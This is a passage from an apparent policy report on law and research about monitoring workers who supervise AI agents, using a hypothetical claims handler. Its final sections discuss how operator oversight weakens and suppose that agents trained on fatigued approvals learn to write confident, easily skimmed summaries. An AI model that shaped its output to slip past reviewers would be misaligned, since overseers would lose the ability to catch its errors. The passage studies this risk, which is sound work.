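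This wording would help Ines because the 44 seconds are accurate but misleading. Its weakness is that a reviewer may corroborate a flag with the same data that produced it, as well as with work samples, personnel files and witness interviews. A lazy reviewer could open the trace, see 44 seconds, and treat the flag as confirmed without asking Ines what she had read beforehand.

The law's definition also depends on how an employer uses a tool. National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026) explains that a security product becomes an automated decision system once its flags inform discipline or dismissal, whatever its vendor calls it. This avoids the gap the AI Act leaves when managers later use a monitor on staff. The definition covers data analytics as well as AI, so it may include the timer, although calculators and databases are exempt.

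The employer does not have to tell Ines about the system until it announces the decision. It must then state in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and name someone she can contact. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that earlier drafts would have given her a copy of twelve months of that data and a right to sue for damages. The final law gives her neither, and no right of appeal. It leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. In a case over discipline, however, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules.

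The law is also much narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill covered evaluations, promotions and job assignments, protected contractors, and required notice before use in most cases. A manager who used the forty flags to lower Ines's rating would probably not break the new law. A union can also agree to waive SB 947 if its contract does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management.

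AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state or collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines a surveillance tool broadly enough to include software that stores traces, and it does not limit the ban to biometric data. A monitor that read Ines's remark about her migraine and labelled her demoralised would therefore be illegal in California, though probably not under the EU's ban. Mondaq's *California Just Expanded Regulation Of Workplace AI Beyond CCPA ADMT* (2026) advises employers to review products that claim to measure engagement, stress or mood. The ban's limits are somewhat unclear because a clause permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety".

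| Rules | Notice to the worker | Review by a person | Appeal | Ban | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | With the decision | Yes, if software was the primary basis for discipline or dismissal | No | Relying solely on software for these decisions; inferring traits protected by discrimination law | 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1883 | No | No | No | AI tools that infer emotions or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 |
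| AB 1331 | No | No | No | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 951 | Details of AI's role in notices of mass layoffs | No | No | None | 1 January 2027 |
| State privacy rules | Before use | Decisions with real human involvement fall outside the rules | Sometimes, instead of an opt-out | None | 1 January 2027 |

### Privacy rules on automated decisions

The privacy rules in the last row add the advance notice that SB 947 lacks. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains that an employer must describe the technology before using it for significant decisions, including promotions, discipline and dismissal. Workers can ask how the software processed their data and how the output affected the decision. They can also opt out, unless the employer offers an appeal to a person who can overturn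 the result. The employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to allocate work or set pay and the technology works without unlawful discrimination.

These rules apply only when software replaces human decision-making, so Ines's rights under them depend on how well a person reviewed the software's output. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) count a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules would apply if a manager copied the forty flags into a dismissal letter, but not if the manager first read the claims files and talked to Ines. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by doing the careful review it should do anyway, but Ines may have difficulty finding out whether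 it did.

The rules also apply only to companies covered by the state's privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These are mostly larger businesses or ones that trade in personal data. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on the same day.

Even together, the Californian rules leave gaps that worker organisations want to close. Their October 2026 report, *Bossware Comes to California*, drew on the experience of 25 workers and called for rights to appeal, to know when employers use monitoring software, and to see and correct the data. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, quotes Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation contributed to the report, on workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to speak to. SB 947's named contact would help with that problem. The coalition is now working on local rules in four regions of the state,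 which SB 947 permits if they protect workers at least as well.

### Union inspections in New South Wales

In late 2025, the New South Wales government introduced a law that regulates the use of AI and automated systems to allocate work and lets union officials investigate digital work systems, according to Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026).

The law is part of the state's health and safety legislation. It requires businesses to consider whether such a system creates unreasonable workloads, performance measures or surveillance. A union official who holds an entry permit and suspects a breach can require the business to help them inspect the system. The employer need not have recognised the union, so officials can also inspect systems in workplaces that have no elected representatives.

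This approach is better suited to Ines's workload of eleven claims before lunch than to her flag over the 44 seconds. An inspector could see how the software sets her workload and whether the one-minute rule makes everyone hurry. Ines could use the findings as evidence, but the inspection would not withdraw her flag, and an official who came only after a suspected breach would have had no say in the original design. Inspections also expose claimants' data to another reader, so officials need the same duty of confidentiality as anyone else who opens a trace.

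Reform elsewhere in Australia is at an earlier stage. Information Age reports that the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute wants federal law to require workplace monitoring to be "fair and reasonable" and to let workers complain to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal.

### A technology representative in every workplace

Atkinson and Collins propose that every workplace in Britain have a technology representative, appointed by a recognised union or, where there is no union, elected by workers. Employers would have to bargain before introducing any system with a material effect on working conditions, and would update an impact assessment every year, which unions could help write. Workers could audit the system if they believed the information in the assessment was wrong.

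Ines sees only her own flags, but a trained representative could compare them with her colleagues' and notice that the timer mostly flags people who read reports on paper. The representative could also raise this before a manager used the flags, whereas individual rights usually begin after someone has been harmed. Doellgast and the labour law professor Valerio De Stefano argue in Portside's article that consulting workers makes new technology less invasive and its introduction smoother. This is their expert judgement, and the article gives no measurements.

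The burden is heaviest for small employers. A representative who spends two hours a week on the role and three days a year in training uses about 15 working days a year. That is less than 0.02% of everyone's working time in a workplace of 400 people, but about 0.85% in a workplace of eight, not counting what the employer pays for the training or an audit. An office of eight may also have no volunteer for the role, or the only volunteer may be the manager's closest ally.

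Small workplaces could share a representative. In Sweden, unions can already appoint regional health and safety representatives for small workplaces that lack their own, provided that at least one union member works there. A regional technology representative would see the same monitoring product in dozens of offices and learn its faults faster than someone who saw it in only one. But they would know less about how each office works and would depend on people like Ines to tell them about the phone call.

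Elected representatives who have no union support would need protection from dismissal, paid time for the work and the power to refer a dispute to someone outside the company. Otherwise an employer could consult them, ignore their answer and still record that it had consulted them.

Copying the idea in the United States would also be legally difficult, because the National Labor Relations Act prohibits employers from dominating or supporting a labour organisation. The National Labor Relations Board has applied this ban to staff committees that managers set up to discuss working conditions. An American insurer that created a panel of claims handlers to negotiate over its agent monitor could therefore break the law, even if it meant well.

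## Court and regulator decisions on workplace monitoring

Several people in Europe have already gone to a court or regulator over rights like these, usually after losing a job, an account or a contract. Their cases concerned bank records, credit scores, ride-hailing apps, warehouse scanners and private messages. None concerned an AI agent, so applying any of these decisions to Ines's trace requires inference.

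### Who opened the file

In 2014 J.M., an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, learned that colleagues had opened his customer records several times at the end of 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had opened the records, when and why.

The bank explained why its employees had opened J.M.'s file but withheld their names. He advised a customer who was a creditor of someone who shared J.M.'s surname, so the bank's auditors had checked him for a conflict of interest and cleared him. J.M. doubted this explanation. The Finnish data protection authority rejected his request because it regarded access logs as data about the employees who had opened the file.

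The dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *Pankki S* (2023) that people have a right to know when an organisation consulted their data and for what purpose. It made no difference that J.M. had been an employee as well as a customer. He could have the names of the colleagues who consulted his data only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then their rights had to be taken into account.

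Ines could rely on this to ask when and why people opened her trace. The GDPR treats automated reading as processing, so the answer should arguably cover the monitor's scans too. The CJEU noted that a log also shows how often and how intensively someone consulted the data, which helps a person check whether the stated purpose is the real one. If somebody opened thirty of Ines's sessions in the week before her appraisal, she would have good reason to doubt that they were looking for faults in the agent.

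Ines would usually not learn that it was her manager who had opened the sessions. J.M. had alleged only that the bank's explanation was untrue, not that his colleagues had acted without instructions, so the court pointed him to the data protection authority, which can demand the whole log. Ines would have a better claim to the name if she suspected that her manager had opened the sessions without authorisation, because she could hardly prove that without it.

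The same rule protects Ines when a claimant asks about the policies and photographs that her trace shows she opened. The claimant could get the dates and purposes but normally not her name. An access log that holds only a login and a time would not be enough to answer either request, which is another reason to record the purpose whenever somebody opens a session.

### What counts as an explanation

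A phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. In October 2019 a federal court agreed that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and that judgment became final.

CK still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new since the judgment. CK went to court again. The judges saw signs that the company had misinformed her, because the score it had shown her indicated very good credit, while the check for the phone company had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

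In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the claimant was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For a timer, the employer can give such an explanation in one sentence by saying that a draft left open for 60 seconds or more would not have raised a flag. For a monitor built on a language model, the employer would have to experiment. It could copy Ines's trace, add the line "phoned claimant yesterday, pipe burst", and run the monitor twenty times on each version, since these models don't always give the same answer twice. If the monitor flagged the original 17 times and the altered copy 3 times, the missing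 line probably explains the flag. If it flagged them 17 and 16 times, something else caused the flag. The test only works with the version of the model that raised the flag, and the vendor may have replaced it by the time Ines asks for an explanation.

Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally ruled out access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. A vendor that refused to show Ines its detection rules because they were trade secrets would therefore have to give them to the authority or a court.

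### Human review that was only symbolic

The explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers decisions that software makes alone. Ines's employer would answer that her manager makes the decisions, and Uber used a similar defence. According to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020), three British drivers and one Portuguese driver sued Uber in Amsterdam in October 2020 after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

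Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, and a specialised team then investigated. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The first court to hear the case accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On paper, this procedure is stricter than the one Ines faces, since only one manager reads her flags.

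In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that Uber had not shown its team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts had depended on a conversation with the team after a first warning. The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, and the court thought it plausible that a person had made the decision.

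The court therefore looked for evidence that a review could have changed the outcome. Ines could ask for the same evidence about her forty flags, including how many flags the manager has withdrawn. If the manager upheld 49 out of 50, the monitor might be excellent, but if most of the flags are false, as they easily can be, a manager who really checked them would have withdrawn many more.

An employer that wants to prove the manager reviewed a flag carefully needs records of what he opened and whom he spoke to, so it must monitor him too. His records can mislead in the same way as Ines's. If he settled a flag by walking over to her desk, the file may show only that he closed it after ten seconds.

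The drivers mainly gained information about how the companies made decisions. Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company that lost a linked case on the same day, argued that details of their fraud detection were trade secrets and would help cheats avoid it. The court called a complete refusal disproportionate, given how badly unexplained dismissals affect workers, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the judges required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

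Metikoš criticises the court for giving this right only to people subject to fully automated decisions. The GDPR requires an explanation "at least in those cases", and Metikoš argues that this wording could also cover decisions in which software only assisted. The Austrian authority had granted a request to explain such a decision in 2020. The CJEU's later ruling on CK's credit check did not settle whether the right extends that far, because it also concerned automated decisions.

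Under the narrow reading, the driver whom Uber interviewed also lost the claim to an explanation. Ines could lose hers after a ten-minute talk with her manager, though she could use the talk to mention the phone call and the plumber's report. The AI Act's right to an explanation should narrow this gap once it applies, because it also covers decisions a person makes with a system's help.

In the Ola case, drivers wanted the company's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and they wanted some of their data in a form a computer could process. The court held that a PDF did not qualify, according to WageIndicator. A representative who wanted to compare the flags of thirty claims handlers would also need a file that a computer could process. But the right to such a file covers only data that a person has provided, and only if the employer relies on consent or a contract to process the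 data, so an employer relying on legitimate interests could still send Ines a PDF.

In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, an Amsterdam judge found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of them and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had sent only more details of the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model.

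### When a flag is itself the decision

Workers can also cite the *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) against an employer who says that a manager made the decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

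The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

That reasoning fits a vendor that runs the monitor and sends the employer a risk score for each operator. If the employer dismisses nearly everyone with a high score, the vendor's scoring would probably count as the decision, and Ines could ask the vendor for an explanation. The reasoning fits less well if her employer runs the monitor, because there is no third party and the employer can explain both the flag and any action taken on it. She would then do better to rely on the Uber ruling and argue that the manager's review was symbolic.

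Neither ruling would do much to help a worker challenge a single flag. A flag that nobody acts on has no significant effect, so the GDPR's ban on automated decisions would not cover it. It is debatable whether the ban would cover a lower rating that cuts a bonus.

### The fine for automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), no person was involved when Uber suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, or when it suspended and sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

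Uber disputes much of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it gives little indication of how many people lost income for a few days. Uber has appealed, according to Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*.

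The decision matters for agent monitoring because the authority treated temporary suspensions as significant. Security software can lock an account as soon as it detects something suspicious, and some employers will want a monitor to lock out an agent's operator in the same way. If a monitor locked out Marek, the freelance translator who works through a platform, he would earn nothing until somebody restored his access, much like the drivers. Ines would still receive her salary, so a lockout would affect her less unless the lost hours counted against her targets.

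An employer could stop an agent's session automatically during an attack, without waiting for a manager, and still allow only a person to suspend the worker.

### Speed as a sign of carelessness

In December 2023 the CNIL also dealt with timings much like Ines's 44 seconds when it fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over data from the handheld scanners workers use to register each item. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that hurried workers make mistakes. Another flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and a third recorded breaks of one to ten minutes.

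The regulator accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in quality and safety. It objected to the precision of the measurements, which could force workers to justify every short pause, and to the company keeping all the data for 31 days. Amazon already had other real-time information it could use to spot problems, and weekly totals would have been enough for much of what it wanted to know.

Ines's one-minute rule rests on the same theory as the 1.25-second indicator. Her employer could check quality simply by rereading a sample of approved claims, so on the CNIL's reasoning it would struggle to justify storing the reading time of every draft under her name. The employer could argue that her case is different because a claims handler approves perhaps twenty payments a day, while a warehouse worker scans items all day, and because a wrong payment may cost far more than a misplaced parcel.

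Amazon rejected the findings and appealed the fine to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Reuters notes that appeals often reduce or cancel big fines on American technology companies, so the regulator's reasoning is a better guide to what an employer should expect from an inspection than to what a court would decide.

### Reading what workers type

The remark about Ines's migraine raises a different problem, because an employer that reads it learns about her private life. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. This court is separate from the CJEU and hears complaints against states. Adams-Prassl cites the case as the source of states' duty to protect employees' private life from employer monitoring.

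Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for several days and accused him of using the account for personal messages. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

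The European Court of Human Rights found, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's privacy. Those courts had not established whether the company had warned him beforehand that it might read the content of his messages. The company had banned personal use of its computers, but the European court said an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

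It also said that national judges in such cases should examine whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how much it read, for how long, and how many people saw the results. The employer needs a legitimate reason, and a stronger one for reading content than for recording that a message was sent. Judges should also consider whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the employer did with the results, and whether the worker had adequate safeguards.

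A notice that the company "logs agent activity for security" would probably fail the first of these questions, because nobody reading it would expect a manager to open their conversations. A monitor that reads every session and shows people only the flagged ones reduces the number of readers but not the amount read. Ines's employer could reduce both by removing remarks unrelated to the task before it stores the trace.

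The employer's one good counter-argument is that Bărbulescu was writing to people close to him, whereas Ines was writing to company software that she knew kept records. Judges might see her remark as part of a work instruction. But the right at stake covers private life as well as correspondence, and a migraine is private even when she mentions it to software, so she would still have a case.

### Works agreements, pilots and private accounts

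Staff representatives can settle many of these questions in advance, but the CJEU decided in *K GmbH* (2024) that they cannot agree to monitoring that the GDPR prohibits. A German company had loaded employees' data into Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, to test the software. Its works agreement allowed the transfer of certain data, such as names and work phone numbers, but the company also transferred salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. The chair of the works council sued for compensation.

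The CJEU held that a works agreement on employees' data must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that judges may review this in full even though the works council and the employer know the workplace best. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the works council's chair €200 for losing control over the data.

If Ines's works council accepted the one-minute timer in exchange for something else, she could still ask a court whether the employer needed it. This helps people whose interests the majority overlooked, such as those who read reports on paper. It also makes a negotiated agreement slightly less certain for employers, which may give them a reason to document why they need each type of data.

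In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend a pilot of several new tools, some using AI, until it had finished consulting its staff committee. The company described the pilot as an experiment, but the judge held that employees were already using the tools, at least in part, so the company had started to introduce them.

Employers often try out software, including monitors, on one team first. By the same reasoning, a trial in Ines's department would count as introducing the monitor once it read real sessions, whatever the employer called the trial. But a French committee normally gives only an opinion, so the employer could switch the monitor back on after hearing it.

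In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to block staff from using ChatGPT on private accounts until it and the employer had agreed on its use. The court refused because the employer could not see what staff typed, although OpenAI could record it, and so could not monitor them through ChatGPT.

The hard cases lie between private accounts and agents that run on company accounts. If a company buys a chatbot subscription with the reporting function switched off, the employer sees nothing but could see a great deal after one click. The Hamburg ruling would probably not protect this employer, because the German test depends on what a system could do. The ruling was also an urgent decision by a court of first instance, which other judges need not follow.

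### How long the cases took

The people who won in court often had little to show for it by then.

| Case | Started | Ruling | What the person had gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bărbulescu* | 2007, when the employer read his messages | 2017 | A finding in his favour and €1,365 in costs |
| *K GmbH* | 2017, when the employer transferred the data | 2025, in the German court | €200 |
| *Pankki S* | 2018, with the request for the log | 2023 | A right to the dates and purposes, but not normally the names |
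| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | By 2019, when CK won her first judgment | 2025 | A right to an explanation, still to be enforced |
| Uber drivers in Amsterdam | 2020, with the lawsuit | 2023 | An order that Uber had not fully obeyed six months later |
| Dutch fine on Uber | 2020, with the complaint | 2026 | No money, since a fine does not go to the drivers |

By the time Ines got a ruling after five years, the vendor would have replaced the monitor several times. Her employer might also have deleted the traces she needed, unless she had asked it early to keep them. The Hamburg and Nanterre cases moved faster because staff representatives used urgent procedures before the software had led to any job losses.

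Most workers never sue, and those who do are unusual. J.M. and Bărbulescu had already lost their jobs, and the four drivers had lost their accounts, so a lawsuit could not damage their relationship with a manager. A union and a campaign group also supported the drivers. Ines still works for the insurer, so suing could damage her relationship with her manager, and the forty flags may cost her only a few hundred euros.

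Enforcement that depends on complaints favours people in the first position. Aloisi adds in *The laws and flaws of AI management in the workplace* that litigants struggle to get evidence and to work out how the software reached its result, and that they must exercise many of their rights individually although the software compares whole teams. A claim over a single flag needs as much technical explanation as a claim over a dismissal but is worth far less money.

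The published decisions therefore contain many dismissals, few lower ratings and almost no information about employers who quietly withdrew a flag after a complaint. They are also a poor guide to how often monitors are wrong. The Amsterdam judges asked whether a person had reviewed the fraud findings, and did not have to decide whether the drivers had cheated. Petra's case cannot appear in these decisions because she does not know that an agent marked her notes as incomplete.

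## Experiments on monitoring, human review and the right to contest

Unlike courts, experimenters can study monitoring before anyone complains, by comparing a group of people they monitor with a group they don't. So far they have mostly monitored students, online volunteers and call-centre staff, and hardly anyone who supervises an AI agent at work.

### Performance and stress

Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, although employers often justify it on those grounds. They also found that monitored workers were more stressed. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covered 94 samples and 23,461 people.

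Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached almost the same result in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, using 70 samples, some of which are probably in both analyses. They expressed each effect as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Effect of monitoring on | All studies | Laboratory studies | Field studies |
|---|---|---|---|
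| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting company resources | 0.09 | Too few studies | Not compared |

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the field studies, the figure is about 59%.

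An effect on stress appears only in the field studies. One laboratory experiment in the analysis asked undergraduates to put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, a task unlikely to cause stress even when someone is watching. But most field studies did not assign workers to monitoring at random, and employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work. The true effect on an ordinary employee could therefore lie anywhere between the two columns.

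Another of their results is a reason for caution about showing Ines her flags. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it gave none. Feedback may be less stressful if Ines can correct a flag, but the analysis compared only systems with and without feedback, so it cannot show whether that is true. Her employer could let her look up her flags when she chooses instead of sending her an alert for each one.

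The evidence on performance has also changed as it has grown. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the first meta-analysis, covered 73 samples and found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and performance on assigned tasks. The correlation was largest (0.20) where the stated purpose was safety or administration, and there was none where the employer gave no purpose. Stress rose in both cases, by amounts that did not differ significantly. If that pattern holds for agent monitoring, telling Ines that her traces exist only for security would not spare her the stress.

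A clear explanation still seems to help in other ways. Workers who understood how their employer monitored them and used the data thought the monitoring was fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs, according to Scientific American's account of Ravid's work.

Some individual studies do find benefits. Scientific American also describes a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork. The best performers' output fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed, without explanation, to switch off the monitoring software, but did not fall when they were told that their good work had earned them the permission. So the software had helped keep their output up, but a manager's explanation could do the same. In a 2020 study, electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more often. If Ines's employer timed her approvals, they might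 likewise become slower without becoming better.

### An algorithm or a person watching

Ines's first reader is a program, and people may react differently to a program than to a manager. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared these reactions in four experiments.

In the first study, 107 people who had been monitored by both humans and algorithms described an occasion of each. They remembered having less autonomy under the algorithm (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and wanting to resist it more. These memories are weak evidence, because people may have been monitored by algorithms in harsher settings than by humans.

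In the second experiment, 157 students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park in groups while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched. After three minutes the observer told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes. Students who believed an AI was watching were more likely to criticise the surveillance afterwards (31%, compared with 7% of the others) and produced fewer ideas (6.07 on average, compared with 8.37).

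In the earlier experiment, the human observer had left the call and come back to deliver the message aloud, whereas the AI feed had stayed throughout and sent text. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two conditions match. The gaps shrank but remained. In the AI group, 12% of participants criticized the monitoring, compared with none in the human group. Participants in the AI group also came up with fewer ideas, averaging 6.18 compared with 7.74.

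No AI was involved in either version. The feed was a video-call account the researchers had set up, and it sent its message whatever the students had written, so the experiments were a small test of false flags. One participant complained that "[it] wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The human observer was equally wrong but got much less criticism. If workers behave like these students, an employer may hear more complaints about an AI monitor than about a manager who makes the same mistakes, and the manager's mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

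These experiments had no group that worked unobserved, so they cannot show whether AI monitoring lowers output compared with no monitoring. The researchers had also expected the loss of autonomy to explain the drop in ideas. It explained the criticism but not the weaker performance, whose cause is still unclear.

In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, and its purpose was either to evaluate staff or to help them improve.

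| Average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy when the purpose was evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Sense of autonomy when the purpose was development | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit when the purpose was evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Intention to quit when the purpose was development | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was development, the differences between algorithm and person could have been due to chance. The purpose mattered far more than the observer, as moving from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit under an algorithm by 0.86 points, three times the gap between algorithm and person. This supports rules on purpose limitation, though participants had no reason to doubt what the company said. Ines would have reason to doubt it, because her manager has access to the security team's dashboard.

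In *Who's watching you?* (2025), Wolff, Niessen and colleagues presented 886 people with descriptions of workplaces that used electronic monitoring. When managers could see the data, participants felt that the monitoring invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about evaluation and accepted the system less, according to FAU's *Article published* (2025), a notice from the researchers' university. The other organisational features varied in the study had limited influence. A rule that keeps Ines's traces with the security team would therefore protect her data in a dispute and probably also make her worry less while she worked.

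### Whether a reviewer can correct the machine

Much of the law on automated decisions relies on a person who can step in. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by public bodies. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human input, but all assume that people can provide the oversight required.

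Green's review concludes that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies require. They follow bad advice from software too often, and when they overrule it, they are poor at picking the cases where it is wrong. The policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and point to the official who signs off its output. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead.

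Experiments on overseers usually use cases with known right answers, so researchers can count how many errors a person catches. Ines's company could run a similar test with 200 old claims whose outcomes are known, some of them with a faulty draft from the agent. If handlers with the agent settled fewer claims correctly than handlers without it, the employer would know that its approval step was not protecting claimants. The employer would also learn whether fast approvals contained more errors than slow ones.

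The review is about government, where the people overseeing an algorithm often have little time and little expertise in the software. Green later told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Hindi's *Green* (2025) reports for the University of Michigan. Ines knows her subject and overrules the agent regularly, so she may do better than the officials in the review, but with eleven claims before lunch she is also short of time.

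### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Most studies of reviewers concern a single prediction or score, but an agent's operator has to follow a long series of actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision needs. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong.

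According to the paper, an operator has to do her own task and check the agent's work at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them, and repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue". Experienced programmers cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Over time, people may lose skills, and those who learn a job with an agent may never acquire them.

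Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Ines's quick approvals could train the next version of her agent in this way.

Much of this evidence comes from neighbouring fields. The paper cites work on aviation, medical alerts and chatbots, programmers' own accounts of boredom, and an experiment that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, none of whom were supervising an agent. The paper presents the loop as a possibility, based on reasoning rather than observation, and calls for empirical research in different workplaces.

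Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise an action, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help only a person who still has the attention to use them, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences cannot replace oversight if users prefer fluent answers.

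A better agent could leave claimants better off even if its overseer gets worse. Suppose an agent drafts 4% of decisions wrongly and Ines catches three-quarters of the errors, so 1% of decisions go out wrong. A later version gets only 0.8% wrong, and Ines, who now rarely finds an error, catches 30% of them. About 0.56% of decisions then go out wrong. The paper's argument is stronger for rare and serious failures, such as an attacker taking over a payment agent, where the average error rate hardly matters and the company needs an attentive overseer.

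### Remedies that create more records

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build support for overseers into their agents, and they want employers to reorganise the work. Several of their proposals would produce new data about Ines.

| Proposal | What it could mean for Ines | What her employer would learn about her |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | She records pay or refuse before the agent shows its draft | How often she and the agent disagree, and who changes their mind |
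| Questions at important moments | Before a large payment she names the evidence it rests on | Her reasons, which the trace now lacks |
| Review time | Software checks whether she reads faster over the weeks while approving as much as before | Her reading time for every draft |
| Planted errors | A few drafts contain a deliberate mistake | Which mistakes she missed |
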